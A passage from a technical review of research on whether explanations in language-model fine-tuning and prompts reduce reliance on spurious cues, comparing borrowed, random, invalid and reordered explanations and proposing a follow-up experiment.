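| e-SNLI, embedding cluster | 70.6 | 88.6 | 77.4 |

On average, borrowed explanations raised accuracy by 2.85 points and matching ones by 10.25. The size of the smaller gain is uncertain because these averages use an accuracy of 85.8% for the model without explanations on e-SNLI with the present-tense cue, while the paper's main results list 76.0%. If 76.0% is right, borrowed explanations helped in all six cases, by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 11.7 for matching ones.

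The average correlations between answers and cues may make borrowed explanations look more effective than they are. On CREAK, the average is 0.116 with borrowed explanations and 0.253 with matching ones, but the first average includes a correlation of −0.427 for the embedding cluster, which offsets two positive ones. A strong negative correlation still suggests that the cue influences the model's answers. Without the minus sign, the average would be 0.401, between the results for matching explanations and for none (0.572). The negative sign may also be an artefact, because the researchers numbered the two clusters arbitrarily and the numbers could have been swapped between runs.

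When the training data had no planted cue, models trained with borrowed explanations reached 86.2% accuracy on CREAK and 90.0% on e-SNLI, both about a point higher than with matching explanations. These models had learned to write a sentence unrelated to the input and then answer correctly, so they must have based the answer on the input, not the sentence.

Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant explanations may "distract" a model, so that it stops relying on the cue, but they didn't test this. The gain could also come from evidence about the rule that remains in an explanation taken from another example. The experiment does show that most of the benefit depends on matching each explanation to its example, since the benefit of a general hint about the rule would have survived the swap.

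Ross and colleagues, whose models answered before they explained, also found that content matters. Their models were less robust to spurious cues when trained on shuffled explanations than when trained on the original ones.

### Random words in place of explanations

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, replaced the explanations with random words. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to rate replies in conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance to the topic. To produce the training data, three other language models each scored and explained every conversation using four different prompts. The researchers averaged the 12 scores and had one of the models merge the 12 explanations. Training on real explanations reduced the test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and rated quality.

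The random-word experiment covered only naturalness and used a single pass through 10,000 training conversations. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted scores, in thousandths, averaged here over the seven test sets.

| Text that accompanied each score in training | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | – |
| The real explanation | 12.4 | 31% |
| Random words from explanations of the same score | 15.0 | 16% |
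| Random words from all explanations | 15.4 | 14% |
| The same, with frequent words drawn more often, same score | 15.9 | 11% |
| The same, with frequent words drawn more often, all scores | 16.0 | 11% |
| Random dictionary words | 16.8 | 6% |

Dictionary words gave little benefit and on several test sets were no better than scores alone. Words from the explanations helped more, even in random order. Taking them from explanations of the same score lowered the error only from 15.4 to 15.0. Shah and colleagues think the random words act as regularisation, much as adding noise to images can improve a vision model. That would fit their finding that models trained on scores alone often began to overfit after the first pass through the data, while models trained with explanations did not.

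However, noise alone doesn't explain why task-related words work better than dictionary words. Words such as "repetitive" and "robotic" carry information about what naturalness means, whatever their order. Predicting them might also help the model learn more useful features than predicting words about unrelated subjects.

In another comparison, the researchers trained some models on reasons for the score and others on statements of how confident one could be in it. Both kinds helped about equally, and combining them added little. But a statement of confidence can also contain a reason. One example calls a response unnatural because its problems are obvious and severe.

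Explanation length mattered little beyond the first 25 to 50 words. Those first words often contained an overall verdict on the reply, so truncated explanations kept much of the relevant content.

Shah and colleagues don't say whether the explanation came before or after the score. If it came after, the random words could have affected the scores only through training. If it came before, the model would also have had to write random words about each new conversation before rating it. The experiment had no planted cue, so it shows that extra text can improve ordinary predictions but gives no direct evidence that random words would stop a model from learning a shortcut. In the odd-one-out experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, random explanations didn't help the agents.

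### Incorrect reasoning in training data

Two papers from 2025 report opposite results for fine-tuning on incorrect chains of thought. In one of them, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, training on incorrect reasoning with correct final answers produced higher final-answer accuracy than training on correct reasoning. On two other question-answering datasets, accuracy was similar. Models trained on correct reasoning were better at the intermediate steps.

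The correct and incorrect explanations had the same structure, and the paper suggests that the models learned this structure and ignored what the explanations meant. This would be a problem for anyone who uses explanations to convey a rule, because a model could learn to produce the expected form of explanation without basing its answers on the reasons in it.

*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) compares sets of reasoning by whether they led to a correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B was most accurate in every category of a social bias test when trained only on reasoning that led to correct answers. The difference may come from the answers themselves, because training on reasoning that leads to a wrong answer also teaches the model that answer. In the first paper, the final answers stayed correct. Neither experiment tests a case where a shortcut fits all the training examples.

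### Swapped and unrelated explanations in prompts

He et al. tested mismatched explanations in prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo. In one version, they randomly swapped GPT-3.5's explanations among the eight demonstrations. In the other, they gave each demonstration a random human explanation from the training set. Both versions did substantially worse than demonstrations with no explanations. They chart the results for NaN, PICD and the first two rounds of ANLI, and report similar patterns on the other datasets.

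Unlike Ludan and colleagues, they describe no attempt to move explanations only between demonstrations with the same label. In a prompt with three entailments, three contradictions and two neutral pairs, an explanation moved at random to another demonstration would land on one with the same label only a quarter of the time. For example, "The kid cannot be doing a trick and eating lunch at the same time" could end up beside a pair labelled entailment.

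After such a swap, the explanation no longer describes its sentence pair, and its conclusion may contradict the label beside it. GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes name the label, which makes the contradiction explicit. The demonstrations then teach the model to write something irrelevant, or to reach a conclusion and give a different answer. Either could make the model less accurate than when it answers directly, so the result doesn't show that a mismatched explanation would hurt if its conclusion agreed with the label.

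Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested four instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks. They replaced explanations with random ones from the same dataset or from another dataset, so that a question about everyday knowledge might come with an explanation about entailment. They report that the models were partly robust to these changes, and take this as a sign that explanations help partly because they fit their examples.

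### Invalid reasoning about the right question

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote explanations that were wrong but still about the right question. They did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts. They tested text-davinci-002, one of the models that Si and colleagues used, on 800 GSM8K problems and all 125 Bamboogle questions.

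In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid explanation adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, which leaves 39. The invalid one finds that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39. An irrelevant explanation describes how many inches Patricia's hair must grow, using different numbers. In the table, GSM8K scores are accuracy and Bamboogle scores are F1 (overlap with the correct answer).

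| Explanations in the demonstrations | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid but relevant | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Right numbers or names, irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Relevant wording, wrong numbers or names | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Relevant, but in a scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant wording, numbers and names | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that invalid reasoning retained 80–90% of the performance under various measures. On GSM8K, it kept 73% of the gain over demonstrations without explanations. Wang and colleagues also see no strong connection between the validity of the demonstrations and the quality of the answers. Results on individual problems suggest that validity mattered more than they conclude. The model was right with only one of the two prompts on 196 problems, and the valid prompt was the successful one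 on 134 of them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The model didn't copy the invalid reasoning. When its final answer was correct, the steps leading to it were nearly always valid. After irrelevant demonstrations, however, the model's own explanations were irrelevant in 15 of the 20 answers that the researchers examined, often covering recurring subjects such as cats and dogs. The low score may also have another cause, because the demonstration paired the question about Leah with 21, a wrong answer taken from the example about Patricia. When the wording was irrelevant but the original numbers and answer were kept, accuracy was 32.8%.

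The researchers conclude that the model had already learned how to solve such problems, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it the form its output should take. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports a similar test on ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose accuracy barely changed when the demonstrations contained invalid reasoning.

Ignoring bad reasoning is useful when the model already knows the task, but a drawback when the explanation is meant to convey a rule the model would not otherwise follow. Wang and colleagues point out that if the task had been to produce invalid reasoning, the model would have failed to learn it. They worry that models may rely too much on prior knowledge and overlook unusual information in the prompt. A result like theirs can't show that models are unable to learn a rule from explanations, because GSM8K gave the model no new rule to learn.

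An explanation with valid reasoning can also mislead a model if the reasoning doesn't apply to the new input. *From Harm to Help* gives an example from reasoning models. A worked solution showed how to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible by splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18. The test question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model reused the idea of two sums of 18, although the new question required an even last digit and a condition on the alternating sum of the digits.

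### Why fine-tuning and prompting may differ

The experiments use different measures, but a simple ratio makes them roughly comparable:

share of the gain kept = (result with altered explanations − result with none) / (result with right explanations − result with none)

A share of 100% would mean that the content makes no difference, and a negative share means that altered explanations are worse than none. For Shah and colleagues' results, the gain is the reduction in error.

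| Experiment | Setting | Altered explanation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | From another example with the same answer | 28% |
| Shah and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Random words from explanations of the same score | 53% |
| Shah and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Random dictionary words | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K | Prompt | Invalid but relevant reasoning | 73% |
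| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K | Prompt | Irrelevant reasoning | −13% |
| He and colleagues | Prompt | Swapped without regard to the label | Below 0 |

The most obvious difference between Ludan and colleagues' result and He and colleagues' is whether the explanations match the labels. Ludan and colleagues' borrowed explanations still fit the answers beside them, while He and colleagues' swapped explanations often support a different answer. Under the earlier Bayesian calculation, explanations that contradict their labels could even count against the intended rule, because someone following that rule would be unlikely to write them.

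The amount of training also differs. Davinci was trained on 1,000 examples several times, which is enough to learn that the explanation is unrelated to the input and can't be used to find the answer. A prompted model has eight demonstrations and no weight updates. It tends to imitate the kind of text in the demonstrations, and if that text is irrelevant, its own explanation may lead it away from the correct answer.

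The models' baselines without explanations also differed. After training on skewed data, davinci's answers depended heavily on the cue, so anything that interfered with learning the shortcut could raise its accuracy. GPT-3.5 could already judge entailment before it saw the demonstrations, so interference was more likely to disrupt a rule that worked.

An experiment could separate these causes by swapping explanations both within and across labels, in prompts and in skewed training data. For now, a small gain from irrelevant explanations in fine-tuning is weak evidence that content doesn't matter.

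### Long explanations in prompts

An explanation can be accurate and relevant and still make answers worse. He et al. first asked GPT-3.5 to explain demonstrations without showing it any human examples. It wrote long explanations, and four of the five models did worse with them than with none. Llama 2 fell from 60.3% to 48.1%. Only GPT-3.5 improved, from 62.4% to 66.0%. They then asked for shorter explanations, which averaged 27 tokens, and tested these on three models.

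| Explanations in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | Vicuna 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Long, by GPT-3.5 without examples | 46.4 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Short, by GPT-3.5 without examples | 56.2 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| By GPT-3.5 with human examples | 57.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 |

(For Vicuna with human examples, another table in the paper gives 62.1%.)

The shorter explanations turned a loss in accuracy into a gain for all three models. For Mistral, they gave nearly the same accuracy as explanations based on human examples. Much of the benefit of the human examples may therefore have come from showing that explanations should be short, which would also explain why the procedure still worked with a mislabelled example.

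He et al. attribute the harm to inconsistencies in the long explanations, which led to wrong predictions. A model that sees long explanations tends to write long ones, and every extra sentence gives it another chance to make a mistake before the answer. Shah et al. saw only diminishing returns from longer explanations in fine-tuning, where a model can learn how to write them from thousands of examples.

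### Human-written and model-written explanations

In prompts, explanations written by a strong model have usually worked as well as human ones or better. Besides the gains from GPT-3.5's explanations, He and colleagues found that explanations by open models helped Vicuna more than human ones did. The average advantage over human explanations was 3.8 points when Vicuna wrote them and 5.6 when Llama 2 did. On HANS, however, Vicuna scored 7.4 points lower with its own explanations than with human ones.

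Dhaini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models. On classification tasks, explanations written by a separate language model often helped most, and were competitive with human-written ones on the two datasets that had both. The usefulness of explanations that a model wrote for itself depended more on which demonstrations the researchers selected. On mathematics, no source of explanations was reliably best.

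People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations will help. In a study by He and colleagues, four of the researchers rated 200 explanations, and three of them preferred GPT-3.5's to the human ones. Yet the long explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote without examples gave lower accuracy than human explanations for four models and about the same for the fifth. Careful manual selection may be more useful. Ludan and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Lampinen and colleagues in which manually selected, high-quality explanations improved few-shot prompts substantially more than unfiltered ones.

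In fine-tuning, human explanations had a modest advantage over those that davinci wrote for itself. To generate davinci's explanations, Ludan and colleagues started with ten examples explained by humans. They showed davinci these and a new example with its correct answer, asked it for an explanation, and added the result to the pool of examples for later prompts. They repeated this until every training example had an explanation.

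| Explanations used in fine-tuning | Accuracy gain, CREAK | Accuracy gain, e-SNLI | Fall in correlation, CREAK | Fall in correlation, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10.0 | 13.1 | 0.308 | 0.316 |
| Written by davinci | 8.3 | 10.1 | 0.347 | 0.223 |

Davinci's explanations gave about four-fifths of the accuracy gain and required one-hundredth as much human writing. This result is the stronger evidence for using model-written explanations against shortcuts, because the training data contained a known cue and the researchers measured how far the model relied on it.

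Different authors may do better in the two settings because GPT-3.5 wrote better explanations than davinci, a much older model. Individual mistakes also matter more in a prompt, where a poor human explanation is one of eight texts for the model to imitate, than in a training set, where it is one of 1,000.

Model-written text may also help because it resembles what the student model would write anyway. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on model-written chains of thought, even ones with wrong final answers, can improve reasoning more than fine-tuning on correct human-written ones. The paper proposes that closeness to the model's own distribution, meaning text the model already assigns high probability to, can matter as much as correctness. Familiarity can't fully explain which explanations work best in prompts, since Vicuna did better with GPT-3.5's explanations than with its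 own.

A model that writes explanations also needs to be given the correct answer. Ludan and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Dhaini and colleagues all provided it. Dhaini and colleagues also tried explanations that models had written to support their own wrong answers, and these were less useful on average.

Even when a model is given the correct answer, it may explain it by the wrong rule if several rules fit the data. A model can explain why a post is offensive because it already has a good idea of what people find offensive. If the intended rule were unusual, such as sorting reviews by their final punctuation mark, a model given only the labels might explain them by sentiment. Its explanations would then support the wrong rule throughout the training set. Ludan and colleagues' ten human examples helped to prevent this by showing davinci what kind of reason to give. But their tasks were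 familiar, so the experiment doesn't show whether ten examples would be enough for a rule the model wouldn't guess.

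## Explanation before the answer or after it

A language model writes from left to right, and each word can depend only on the text before it, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes before the answer. In *explain-then-predict*, the model writes the explanation first, while in *predict-then-explain* it gives the answer and then the explanation. The table shows both formats for a question adapted from an example in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024): who can probably pitch a baseball faster, (A) a nerd or (B) a bodybuilder?

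| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict | Bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds. Answer: B |
| Predict-then-explain | Answer: B. Bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds. |

With the second format, a user who only wants the answer can stop the model after "B" and save the rest of the tokens.

In symbols, with x for the input, r for the explanation and y for the answer, the probability of the whole output is:

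explain-then-predict: p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | r, x)

predict-then-explain: p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

In the first line, the answer's factor p(y | r, x) contains the explanation. In the second line, the answer's factor is p(y | x), so nothing the model later writes about this input can change the answer. (This assumes that the model picks its words one at a time. Some programs compare several complete outputs and keep the most probable one, and then a later explanation could tip the balance.)

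Both lines correctly split up the same joint probability, so a model that had learned it perfectly would give each answer the same overall probability in either order. Real models give different probabilities because one factor can be much harder to compute than another. For example, 32 + 42 − 35 is easier to compute in two written steps than in one.

In predict-then-explain, explanations can still help, but only by changing p(y | x), either because the model has read explained demonstrations or because it was fine-tuned on explanations. Comparing the two orders therefore helps to distinguish the three mechanisms. The comparison works less well with reasoning models, since they write a chain of thought before either format begins.

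### The first comparison, on e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues tried both orders when they published the e-SNLI explanations in 2018, using networks far simpler than today's language models. In the answer-first version, a classifier predicted a label from the premise and hypothesis, and a second component generated an explanation for that label. The two components shared the part of the network that processes the sentences, so training on the explanations could improve the labels.

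The explanation-first version used two separate networks. The first generated an explanation from the premise and hypothesis. The second predicted a label from the explanation alone, so it computed p(y | r) rather than p(y | r, x).

| Version | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0 | – |
| Answer first | 84.0 | 34.7 |
| Explanation first | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7 | 64.3 |

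Explaining before answering lowered accuracy by more than two points, while explaining afterwards made no difference. The loss came from the quality of the model's explanations, because the label network got 96.8% of labels right when given human explanations.

The higher share of correct explanations is harder to attribute to the order. The researchers trained the explanation-first generator on explanations alone and chose the version that predicted them best, but they chose the answer-first network for its label accuracy. One would expect this difference to give the explanation-first generator better explanations regardless of order.

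Camburu and colleagues argue that a correct label from the explanation-first version is more likely to rest on the right reason. Its label network doesn't receive the hypothesis, so it can't respond directly to the word "sleeping" in it. But the network that writes the explanation does receive the hypothesis, so the word may still influence the label through the explanation. Human explanations also nearly always give away the label, as the 96.8% shows, so choosing an explanation is close to choosing a label. The comparison used SNLI's ordinary test set, where most cues still work, so a network that relied less on them could have lost accuracy for that reason.

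### Order in prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a few demonstrations with written-out reasoning can greatly improve a large model's answers to arithmetic and other reasoning problems. When the reasoning came after the answer instead, the model did about as well as with no reasoning. For those problems, reading worked solutions in the demonstrations evidently wasn't enough, and the model had to write out its own steps before answering. The result has limited bearing on ambiguous demonstrations, because it is clear without an explanation that an arithmetic problem asks for the correct number.

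A broader comparison comes from Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. They tested four models on 250 examples from each of three datasets:

- In SYNTH, an artificial dataset, the model has to combine two facts. One question is who hangs out with a student. The explanation is that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, so the answer is Mary. Another person in the text merely *agrees with* a student.
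- AdvHotpot has questions that require two paragraphs, which come mixed with two misleading ones.
- The third dataset is e-SNLI.

The prompts contained 16, 6 and 32 demonstrations respectively. Each table cell lists accuracy without explanations, with the explanation before the answer, and with the explanation after it.

| Model | SYNTH | AdvHotpot | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
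| GPT-3 davinci | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

Neither order is better overall. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, both gave a gain of less than one point. But the results vary much more with the explanation first, from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 15, than with the answer first, where they range from a loss of 6 to a gain of 9. We would expect this from the formulas, because an explanation can change the answer, for better or worse, only if the model writes it first.

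With the explanation after the answer, text-davinci-002 reached 81.1% on SYNTH, a nine-point gain. The model answered before explaining anything about the new question, so the gain must come from the explanations in the demonstrations. It was about three-fifths of the gain from explaining first. Explanations in the prompt can therefore help a model even when it doesn't write one before answering. However, this gain was clear in only one of twelve cases, and the averages for this model come from just three sets of demonstrations. Honda and Oka's comparison with GPT-4o did not test explanations placed after the answer.

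Of the three, AdvHotpot comes closest to testing whether a model relies on shortcuts. In one example, the question is how many chapters a Japanese artist's best-known manga has. The paragraph about this manga gives 24, and a misleading paragraph with almost the same wording gives 64 for another title. A model that only looks for a sentence of the right form can easily pick the wrong number.

On this dataset, putting the explanation before the answer helped all four models, by 3 to 5 points, and putting it after the answer helped none. Several of the differences are smaller than the variation between sets of demonstrations, so the agreement across models is more convincing than any single figure. However, the misleading paragraphs test whether a model can ignore a distraction, not which rule it would adopt if a spurious cue matched the answer in every demonstration.

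Explaining first doesn't always protect a model even from a distraction. For the manga question, InstructGPT correctly named the artist's best-known work, but then used the misleading number in its explanation, writing that the work has 64 chapters, and so answered 64.

A model may also write an explanation and then disregard it. On SYNTH, the answer followed from InstructGPT's explanation in 64.8% of cases when the explanation came first, compared with 95.2% when the answer came first. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test for this, in which the experimenter cuts the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asks for the answer. If the answer stops changing early, the rest of the reasoning probably did not produce it.

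### Small models trained on a larger model's explanations

Fine-tuned models have usually been more accurate when trained to give the answer before the explanation. Wadhwa and colleagues studied this in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from text written by a larger "teacher" model. The teacher, Mistral 7B, was given each training question with its correct answer and wrote an explanation. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities).

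The researchers also scrambled the words of each explanation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged here over the three datasets.

| Training output | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.7 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.7 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Scrambled explanation, then answer | 36.4 | 34.5 | 27.2 |
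| Answer, then scrambled explanation | 70.1 | 74.2 | 71.6 |

Explanations improved accuracy in both positions, and putting the answer first was better for every model on every dataset. Models trained with the answer first could stop after giving it in the test, so their advantage must come from how the explanations changed the weights during training. Measurements inside GPT-2 support this. On questions that all versions got right, the version trained with explanations after the answer reached the right answer at an earlier layer than the others.

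Scrambling explanations placed after the answer had little effect, with about 86% of the average gain remaining, but scrambling those placed before it severely hurt performance. Part of the reason may be that the students never reached a usable answer. QuaRel has two choices, so guessing gives 50%, yet all three students scored between 20% and 46%. When the researchers replaced many of the words with a mask symbol instead of scrambling them, students that explained first often wrote mask symbols until they hit the length limit.

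Those collapses therefore don't show that an explanation must be coherent for a model to benefit from *reading* it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) inserts finished reasoning into the model's context, so the model doesn't have to write it. Removing the sentences that state the answer made little or no difference there, even when the remaining sentences were also shuffled. Shuffling sentences disrupts a text less than shuffling words, but the contrast suggests that Wadhwa and colleagues' students failed mainly because they had to produce gibberish before answering.

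Further tests show what the students needed from an explanation placed after the answer. The explanations averaged 36 tokens, and the researchers kept only the 15 most influential tokens in each. They chose these using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output. For the pitcher, the tokens kept included "body", "builders", "strength" and "throw". The figures below are for QuaRel, averaged over the three students.

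| Text after the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.8 |
| Full explanation | 76.9 |
| 15 most influential tokens | 77.7 |
| Up to 15 words picked by people | 73.4 |
| 15 words similar in meaning to the answer | 69.2 |

A short list of the right words worked as well as a full explanation, while words that merely resembled the answer didn't help. So the words have to give some information about how the question and the answer are connected, but they don't have to form a sentence.

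Ross and colleagues' models also answered first but did worse with shuffled explanations, seemingly because the shuffling was different. Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the words within each explanation and left it with its own question, whereas Ross and colleagues gave each sentence pair an explanation from another pair. When BART-large trained on 1,000 pairs, matching explanations raised its accuracy on SNLI-Hard by 1.6 points, and swapped ones lowered it by 1.8. These results suggest that when the explanation follows the answer, it matters which words go with which example, but the order of the words hardly matters.

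The kind of explanation can matter too. On the hard CommonsenseQA questions, explanations of the right answer had helped BART-large a little, but explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered its score by 3.7 points. These still didn't help when cut to the same length as the first kind. In Honda and Oka's prompts, however, arguments for every label helped GPT-4o on adversarial inputs. GPT-4o could weigh these arguments before answering, whereas BART-large gave its answer first, and training on text about the wrong answers may just have distracted it from the right one.

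There are reasons to be cautious about Wadhwa and colleagues' gains. They left most training settings at their defaults, and Gemma 2B without explanations did slightly worse than the older GPT-2 on OpenBookQA, which suggests that the training suited some models badly. Explanations may have made up for that. The example they print also begins with "The answer is B because". If many explanations did the same, the students that supposedly explained first often gave their answer within the first few words, and the two orders differed less in practice than in name. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the experiment measures only ordinary accuracy.

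### Training on answers and explanations separately

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) found that neither order beats training on answers alone for tasks such as finding the topic of a text or deciding whether its author supports a position. They argue that such tasks usually depend on understanding a few key parts of the input, not on a series of reasoning steps.

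They collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 types of task and had Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial model from Tencent, explain the training examples. After filtering and some manual correction, they had 252,507 explanations. The model saw the correct label each time, which improved the explanations considerably. Examples of good explanations made the results wordier and more alike, so the researchers left them out. (He and colleagues had found human examples helpful, but with GPT-3.5, which wrote too much without them.)

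The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models in five ways. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on the tasks with the shortest and the longest explanations, followed by its average over all five tasks in the test.

| Name | What the model learns to write | Reading comprehension | Reading with common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Only | The answer | 87.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
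| Reason | The explanation, then the answer | 84.9 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| Explain | The answer, then the explanation | 85.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 |
| Mix | The answer or the explanation, as separate examples | 87.2 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| Align | The same, with a separate loss for each | 87.7 | 90.2 | 88.8 |

In the test, a model can answer directly, explain and then answer, or answer and then explain. Explaining afterward doesn't change the answer, so the researchers scored only the first two. The table shows direct answers for every model except Reason, which had learned to answer only after an explanation.

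As in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments, the answer-first order did better than the explanation-first order. But here both did worse than training on answers alone (Label-Only), and only Align did better. Align's lead for this model is just 0.3 points, but it is more credible than a gap that small would usually be, because Align beat Label-Only on all five tasks, and did so at the other reported model sizes too.

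#### Why the separate loss helps

Mix and Align both turn each training example into two. One asks for the answer and the other for the explanation, so neither text comes before the other. They differ in how they add up the loss:

Mix: (loss on all answer tokens + loss on all explanation tokens) / number of all tokens

Align: loss on answer tokens / number of answer tokens + loss on explanation tokens / number of explanation tokens

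In Mix, a long explanation outweighs a short answer in the loss. Align gives equal weight to the average loss on the answer and the average loss on the explanation, however long the explanation is. When the researchers varied these weights, equal weights worked best.

The scores fit this account. Ordinary training on both texts did the most harm on the task with the longest explanations, where Explain scored 12 points below Label-Only and Mix nearly 7 below, while Align did not fall behind. But the explanations' share of the loss can't fully explain the results, because Wadhwa and colleagues' explanations were also much longer than the answers, and their student models still gained from them. The type of task may account for the rest, as Shi and colleagues believe, since a model can learn more from explanations of commonsense questions than from explanations of topic labels.

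#### Why explaining first lowered the scores

Models trained with Mix or Align can either answer directly or explain first, which allows a cleaner comparison of the two orders than separate models do. With the same weights, the 7-billion-parameter Align model averaged 88.8 when it answered directly and 81.8 when it explained first. Most of Reason's shortfall therefore probably comes from writing an explanation first at test time rather than from what the model learned in training.

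Annotators looked at 200 cases from each of two tasks where this model answered incorrectly after an explanation but correctly without one. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, and few were errors of logic. The explanations tended to go through the whole input piece by piece, and misreading one piece was enough to make the conclusion wrong, while a direct answer could depend on only the few words that mattered.

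This finding could mean that the model efficiently relies on a few key words that are the right ones, or that it takes a shortcut by following a spurious cue. The scores can't distinguish the two because the test data came from the same sources as the training data.

#### Tasks that the model had not trained on

Shi and colleagues also trained models on all but one type of task in the collection, then tested them on the excluded type. Here they compared only Label-Only and Align, both with direct answers. The figures are again for the 7-billion-parameter model.

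| Unseen task | Before training | Label-Only | Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 72.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Stance detection | 71.5 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Chinese linguistics | 37.0 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Reading with common sense | 67.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

Most of the improvement came from training on answers to other tasks. Explanations added between 0.5 and 2.4 points, with larger gains for smaller models. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Shi and colleagues point out that the Align model beat an untrained Qwen model ten times its size on the first two tasks, but on reading comprehension the Label-Only model also beat the larger model.

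Annotators rated the Align model's explanations of its answers on unseen tasks about as highly as Hunyuan-turbo's, and higher than those of a model trained only on the task in question. The Align model wrote its explanations after answering, so the ratings show that it can justify an answer well but don't show how it reached that answer.

Nobody tested Reason or Explain on unseen tasks, so the gains don't show which order is better. They are evidence that explanations can help a model beyond its training tasks. A new type of task also differs from an adversarial test set, in which the task stays the same but a known shortcut fails.

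### Order when the training data contain a spurious cue

In these fine-tuning experiments, answering first gave higher accuracy on ordinary test data. None of the studies discussed here varies the order while a planted cue is in the training data, so they don't show whether answering first also protects better against shortcuts. Ludan and colleagues put the explanation before the answer throughout, including in their appendix experiments. Ross and colleagues always put it after, because earlier work had found this more accurate, and left other arrangements to future research. Comparing their results reveals little about the effect of order, since the models, cues and amounts of data also differ.

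One reason to expect the ranking to change is that, when the answer comes first, a model trained on the skewed username data can base its answer on the @ and use the post's content only for the explanation.

When the explanation comes first, the answer is easy to read off it, and the @ can do harm only by influencing the explanation or by making the model override what it has written. How much this helps depends on how early the explanation reveals the answer. In the username data, the explanations for the two answers can differ from the third word ("This post implies" or "This post does not imply"), before the model has written anything about the content. An explanation in e-SNLI usually has to relate the two sentences first, so the order may matter more there.

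An experiment to settle the matter could reuse Ludan and colleagues' skewed training sets for CREAK and e-SNLI, with their four cues, and fine-tune a current model in four ways:

| Training output | How the model answers in the test | How explanations can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Directly | Not at all |
| Explanation, then answer | After an explanation | Through the weights and the written text |
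| Answer, then explanation | Directly | Through the weights |
| Answer and explanation as separate examples | Once directly, once after an explanation | Through the weights, with and without the written text |

The last row is the most useful, because it compares both ways of answering with the same weights. Some of its explanations would have to end with the answer, so that the model learns to answer after explaining. The answer should make up the same share of the loss in all the versions with explanations. Otherwise, a difference between orders might only reflect how much the model was trained on the answer. The measures would be accuracy on ordinary test data and the correlation between the model's answers and the cue.

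If the answer-first model relied on the cue as little as the explanation-first model, developers could get the same protection against the cue without generating an explanation at every use. If its predictions correlated with the cue about as strongly as those of the model trained on answers alone, the protection in Ludan and colleagues' experiments would have come mostly from the text that davinci wrote before answering.

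Random error would be a problem with the original test sets. At 80% accuracy, a score on 500 inputs has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the orders in the studies above often differed by only 3 or 4 points. Using 2,000 test inputs would halve the standard error, and five training runs per condition would show how much the results vary. Including a set of models trained on ordinary data for comparison, the experiment would need 200 fine-tuned models, costing about $2,000 at the $10 each that Ludan and colleagues paid.

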